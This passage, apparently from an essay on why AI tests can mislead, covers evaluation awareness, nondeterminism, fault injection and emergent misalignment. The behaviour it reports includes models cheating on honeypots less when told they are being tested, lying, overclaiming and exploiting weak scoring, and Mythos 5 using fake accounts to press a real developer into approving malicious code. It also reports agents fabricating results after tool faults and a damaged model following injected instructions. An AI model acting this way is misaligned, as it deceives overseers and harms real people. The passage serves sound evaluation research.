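A tester without access to the activations can tell the model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a honeypot, a test environment that contains a tempting way to cheat. peralice added one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

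| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is more direct evidence of a change in behaviour than the 43% from Anthropic's transcripts, because it compares what the model did with and without the added line. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths but barely affected Fable 5.1's. The line may also have acted as a reminder to behave well, so a good control would be an equally long line that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

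Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression was that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the low cheating rate on honeypots reflects the model's ability to recognise them more than its honesty.

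Testers can also make the test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding realistic names and email headers to an implausible task may therefore be wasted effort. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

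### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

Recognising a test does not always make a model more careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they think nothing real is at stake. In that case, a is larger than b in the formula, and a test would make the model look more dangerous than it is in use.

A model can be wrong about what is real, so a failed test still matters even if the model noticed it was being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

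Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

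Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognized that they were being evaluated. More passing results on the same test would not settle the disagreement, because they would be expected under either explanation.

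## Long tasks and updated models

A test can be misleading even if the model cannot tell it is being tested. During a long task, each token or action becomes part of the next input, so a disturbance can have effects long after it ends. Over weeks and months, developers change the model and the software around it, so the system in use may no longer be the one that passed the test.

### How fast small differences grow

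Suppose someone runs a system twice from almost the same starting state. If δ₀ is the initial difference between the runs, the difference after n steps is often roughly

|δₙ| = |δ₀| e^(λn)

The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, small differences grow exponentially, which is a defining sign of chaos. If it is negative, they die away, as they do in a damped engine.

With a λ of 0.1 per step, a starting difference of one in a million reaches 1 after ln(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138 steps. A difference a thousand times smaller takes only 69 steps longer, so starting the runs closer together delays the divergence but does not prevent it. With a λ of −0.1, the difference would halve about every seven steps.

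This formula fits text only loosely, because a difference between two texts cannot start small and grow smoothly. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly altered the numbers representing a prompt in a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The software always picked the most probable token. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the two texts began identically, and the difference in activations sometimes shrank. Then one token changed and the runs separated abruptly. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers preferred to count the tokens before the first difference.

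The disturbance also has to stay in the model's context window until it changes a token. Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could use. With windows of intermediate length, the altered prompt left the window before it changed a token, so the texts never diverged.

Farid notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) that no one has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation. The context grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state, and statements about loops can apply only to the most recent text.

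The exponent is easier to measure if the software feeds back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. Jones did this with a fixed prompt in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) and found both chaotic and repeating behaviour, depending on the steering and the randomness setting. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. This system differs from ordinary generation, but it shows that the same model can be much more sensitive to tiny differences in one state than in another.

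### Escaping a repetition

A model stuck repeating a sentence gives "how fast does it recover?" a fairly exact meaning. The answer depends on the temperature, T, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens by dividing their scores. At T = 0 it always picks the highest score. If the token that continues the loop leads its only serious competitor by Δ, the chance of leaving at that point is

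1/(1 + e^(Δ/T))

With a lead of 6 and a temperature of 1, the chance of escaping on each repetition is about 0.25%, so the model would escape after about 400 repetitions on average. At a temperature of 0.5, it would take about 160,000.

Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models, the lead grows with each repetition and then levels off. A loop is therefore easiest to leave early, so a tester should record when a disturbance came and how large it was. Farid also tried three automatic ways of adjusting the temperature or undoing the loop. They removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

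### Rounding errors and different answers

Some disturbances to a long output come from the computer itself. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A common 16-bit format, BF16, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds each small number to 1 in turn, each sum rounds back to 1. The order depends on details such as how many processors share the work and how many requests they handle together.

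In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The software always picked the most probable token, so in theory every combination should have given the same text. The table compares BF16 with FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. "Spread" is the standard deviation across the 12 combinations.

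| Model, test and number format | Questions with differing text | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) | Average spread in answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24, BF16 | 100% | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| The same, FP32 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500, BF16 | 99.6% | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| The same, FP32 | under 6% | 0.12 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500, BF16 | 90.2% | 0.83 | 53 |

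The texts diverged where two tokens were almost equally probable. In one example, the model chose "know" over "have" in one run, with probabilities of 50% and 44%. In another run, it chose "have", which was more probable by a hundredth of a percentage point. The DeepSeek model works through a problem at length before answering, so one changed word can affect thousands of later tokens.

A different word in the output, such as "that" instead of "the" in an example from Yuan and colleagues, may not change whether the answer is correct. The text differed on nearly every MATH500 question, but total accuracy varied by only about one point.

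But, as with reworded prompts, many answers can change while the total stays stable. If 108 of the 500 answers were independent coin tosses and the rest never changed, accuracy would also have a standard deviation of 1.04 points. On AIME'24, the spread of 9.15 points is about what 30 coin tosses would produce. These comparisons are only illustrations, since 12 combinations give just a rough estimate of the spread.

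Other people's requests can also affect an answer, because commercial services process many requests together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as a primary reason that model services seem random to users. It also reports that special software can produce outputs identical to the last bit, though this has drawbacks. Using FP32 throughout also helps a lot, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs compared with BF16.

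### Agents that take different routes

An agent's early choices affect which files it reads and which commands it runs, so small differences between runs have more ways to grow. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 software repairs. They ran each set-up ten times, and its best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between runs but did not make the success rates more consistent.

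Different routes often led to different outcomes. In one set-up, an agent using the model Devstral-2 at temperature 0 solved 35% of the tasks on average in a single attempt, but solved 60% at least once in five attempts. It must therefore have succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on at least about a quarter of the tasks.

In one task, two runs of another model were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite results to this difference in wording, but we can't rule out a later cause from only two runs. A tester could check by starting many runs from each phrase and comparing their success rates.

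Longer tasks have more such points of divergence. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on office work in web applications and found that scores varied most on tasks involving several applications. One of the repeated runs scored zero.

### Failed tools

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system handles it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use of the method to chaos engineering, the practice of causing failures in working services, which began at Netflix. Despite its name, chaos engineering is unrelated to Lyapunov exponents.

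For agents, the closest equivalent of a bomb test is probably to make a tool fail at a chosen moment, then measure whether the agent still completes the task and how many extra steps it takes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used this test on six models across 24 tasks. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task. An agent counted as recovered if the simulated files, accounts or bookings ended in exactly the same state as in an undisturbed run of the same model.

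| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as an undisturbed run | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63.3% | 0 |
| Time-out | 92% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible but wrong value | 59% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The first row shows that two undisturbed runs ended differently from each other 37% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Without that baseline, every fault would appear to have caused failures in about 40% of runs or more.

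The number of extra steps is the closest measure here to a damp time, but the averages include runs that never recovered, and the software stopped every run after 15 tool calls. A fairer measure would be the share of agents that recover within, say, five extra steps.

A wrong value that looked plausible was the hardest fault to notice. It rarely changed the final state, but an agent could still repeat it to the user, and that error would not be counted in this measure of recovery. Telling the two tested models to check every result did not improve detection.

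Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked agents' final answers against the truth. Across 2,100 runs with faults, four agents answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in another 6% to 26%. One agent received only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the real total was 48,750.

The type of fault strongly affected how the agents failed. When a tool returned incomplete data, 38% of answers were fabricated and 40% were correct. When the computer refused access to a file, only 7% were correct, but 78% of runs ended without a false claim. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered at similar rates, 68% and 63%, but Haiku fabricated answers more than three times as often, so recovery rates alone would have made the two agents look almost equally safe.

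Some of the faults did not disturb anything. In 84 of the 307 runs where the software tried to return incomplete data, the tool's output contained nothing to remove or alter. Kaynar and colleagues still counted these runs, so the true fabrication rate for incomplete data is probably higher than 38%. The F-1's pulser had a similar problem.

The faults also differed in how long they lasted. Time-outs, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, so 87.5% of them would clear within three retries. The agents were correct in only 55% to 60% of these runs, although they would have failed some of the tasks even without the faults. Refused access was permanent, so an agent could succeed only by finding another route. A test with permanent faults therefore measures how well an agent finds alternatives rather than how well it recovers from a brief disturbance.

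Adding a second model to monitor the agents, supported by software that checked their answers against the tools' output, raised correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut fabrication from 17% to 11%. The monitor changes the system, so a tester has to repeat the test with it in place.

The position of an error message can affect whether a model recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that when a temporary error was left in the tool's output, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Adding a new user message that described the error and what to do next raised success on one benchmark by 10 to 14 points. Some of this gain came from the advice in the message, but placement still mattered in controlled comparisons with identical advice. A recovery rate therefore depends on both the model and the software that passes errors to it.

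### Damage inside the model

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues disturbed the model instead of its tools. In each of more than 4,300 agent runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight to imitate a memory fault. The fault lasted for the whole run.

When a damaged model produced a badly formed tool call, the agent still completed the task in 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Some agents noticed that nothing had changed and tried again. No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeated one token until it reached its limit, partly because the benchmark ended such runs for lack of progress.

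Faults increased average output by 38%, which Rubey and colleagues attribute to recovery. Their breakdown does not support this well, because runs with token storms produced 96% of the extra tokens.

On average, the faults barely changed how often Qwen3.6-27B followed malicious instructions hidden in its data. But one fault raised the rate of successful attacks from 31% to 43%, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The researchers picked this fault because it had already caused such a failure, then repeated every task with the same damaged weight. Ordinary performance rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so a test of ability alone would not have found the problem.

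### When the tested system changes

A system whose behaviour changes over time is non-stationary, and earlier tests may not predict its later responses. Farid describes training as a slower clock than generation. A test result applies to the model at one point in its training.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights. Other updates leave the weights unchanged but can still change what the system does. For example, an agent that could only read email may gain a tool for sending it, so a mistake that was once harmless could now result in a message to a customer. New tools also interact with the old ones, and going from ten tools to fifteen increases the number of possible pairs from 45 to 105.

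Memory makes one run depend on earlier ones. If a faulty tool gives an agent a wrong value and the agent saves it in its notes, the error can return weeks later, even after someone has repaired the tool. Memory can also act a little like training. Farid cites work in which a simplified attention layer carries out a training step on examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A test that starts with empty memory may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent with six months of notes will behave.

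The inputs can change too. A company might test a model on typed questions, then start using it to read scanned contracts. The 3/n rule still gives an upper bound on the failure rate for typed questions, but not for the contracts.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment shows how far a model's behavior can depart from earlier test results after an update. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar case, in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

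Suppose a tester had checked 1,000 answers before this fine-tuning and found nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, the rate of bad answers was below 0.3%. That bound was correct for the original model but no longer applied after the fine-tuning, even though the training data covered only one subject.

The researchers then steered the retrained model with an honesty vector taken from the original one. In two versions of the method, the honesty score rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original level, but 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers were still misaligned. Anyone who retested only honesty would have concluded that the model was better than the original. The vector still worked after the fine-tuning, so some earlier measurements can remain useful.

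The damage also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad but uneven misalignment. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning could predict some of the differences between questions. These predictions could help testers decide what to check first, but they are too incomplete to replace a new test.

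The amount of training or the number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to whether an update is safe. The fault that made Slack attacks much more successful changed only two bits. Many larger changes probably do no harm, but no one has established how small a change must be for a tester to skip the retest.

### What a retest requires

A tester can detect a large change with a few questions if they cover more than the subject of the new training. At a misalignment rate of 40.7%, ten varied questions would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one bad answer. Rare failures require many more trials. If the developer updates the model every two weeks, the tester would need 78,000 trials a year to repeat, after each update, the 3,000 needed to put a failure rate below one in a thousand.

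For the same reason, small changes in success rates take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points in a typical agent takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark for each version. Detecting an improvement of one point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 repair tasks, per version.

Using the same tasks and disturbances before and after an update can reduce the number of runs needed to detect a change. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks before the update and 120 after it. If the two sets of tasks were different, this difference could easily be chance. But suppose the tasks were the same, and 30 passes became failures while only 10 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about twice in a thousand comparisons.

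The tester should count changes in both directions, because almost any change in the weights will alter some near-tied tokens and so reverse some outcomes. Pairing helps less if the agent's results often vary even without an update.

The comparison is meaningful only if the tester records the whole system, including its weights, number format, prompts, tools and memory. After adding a tool, the tester should make it fail in the new tests, both alone and together with the existing tools. For an agent with memory, some runs should start from copies of realistic notes. It would also help to keep an older model with a known fault and confirm that the test still detects that fault.

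### Is a frozen model more repeatable than an engine?

A model with frozen weights is arguably a better test subject than any engine, because every copy is identical and the weights don't wear out. In 1966, two nearly identical pulse-gun shots led to opposite outcomes, and the engineers could not repeat either one exactly. Woo and colleagues used software that reproduces every token when given the same request, so they could change only how an error reached the model and rule out random sampling as the cause of any difference.

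A tester who finds a failure can save the complete state, replay it and change one thing at a time. But a thousand identical runs count as only one trial when estimating how often a failure occurs, so the tester still has to vary the task, the timing or the disturbance.

A program can also be repeatable without being stable, giving the same answer to the same input every time but a completely different answer after a tiny change. Most services do not guarantee even exact repeats. Even if an agent's weights are frozen, the files, websites and notes it works with keep changing, so it may never face exactly the same situation twice.
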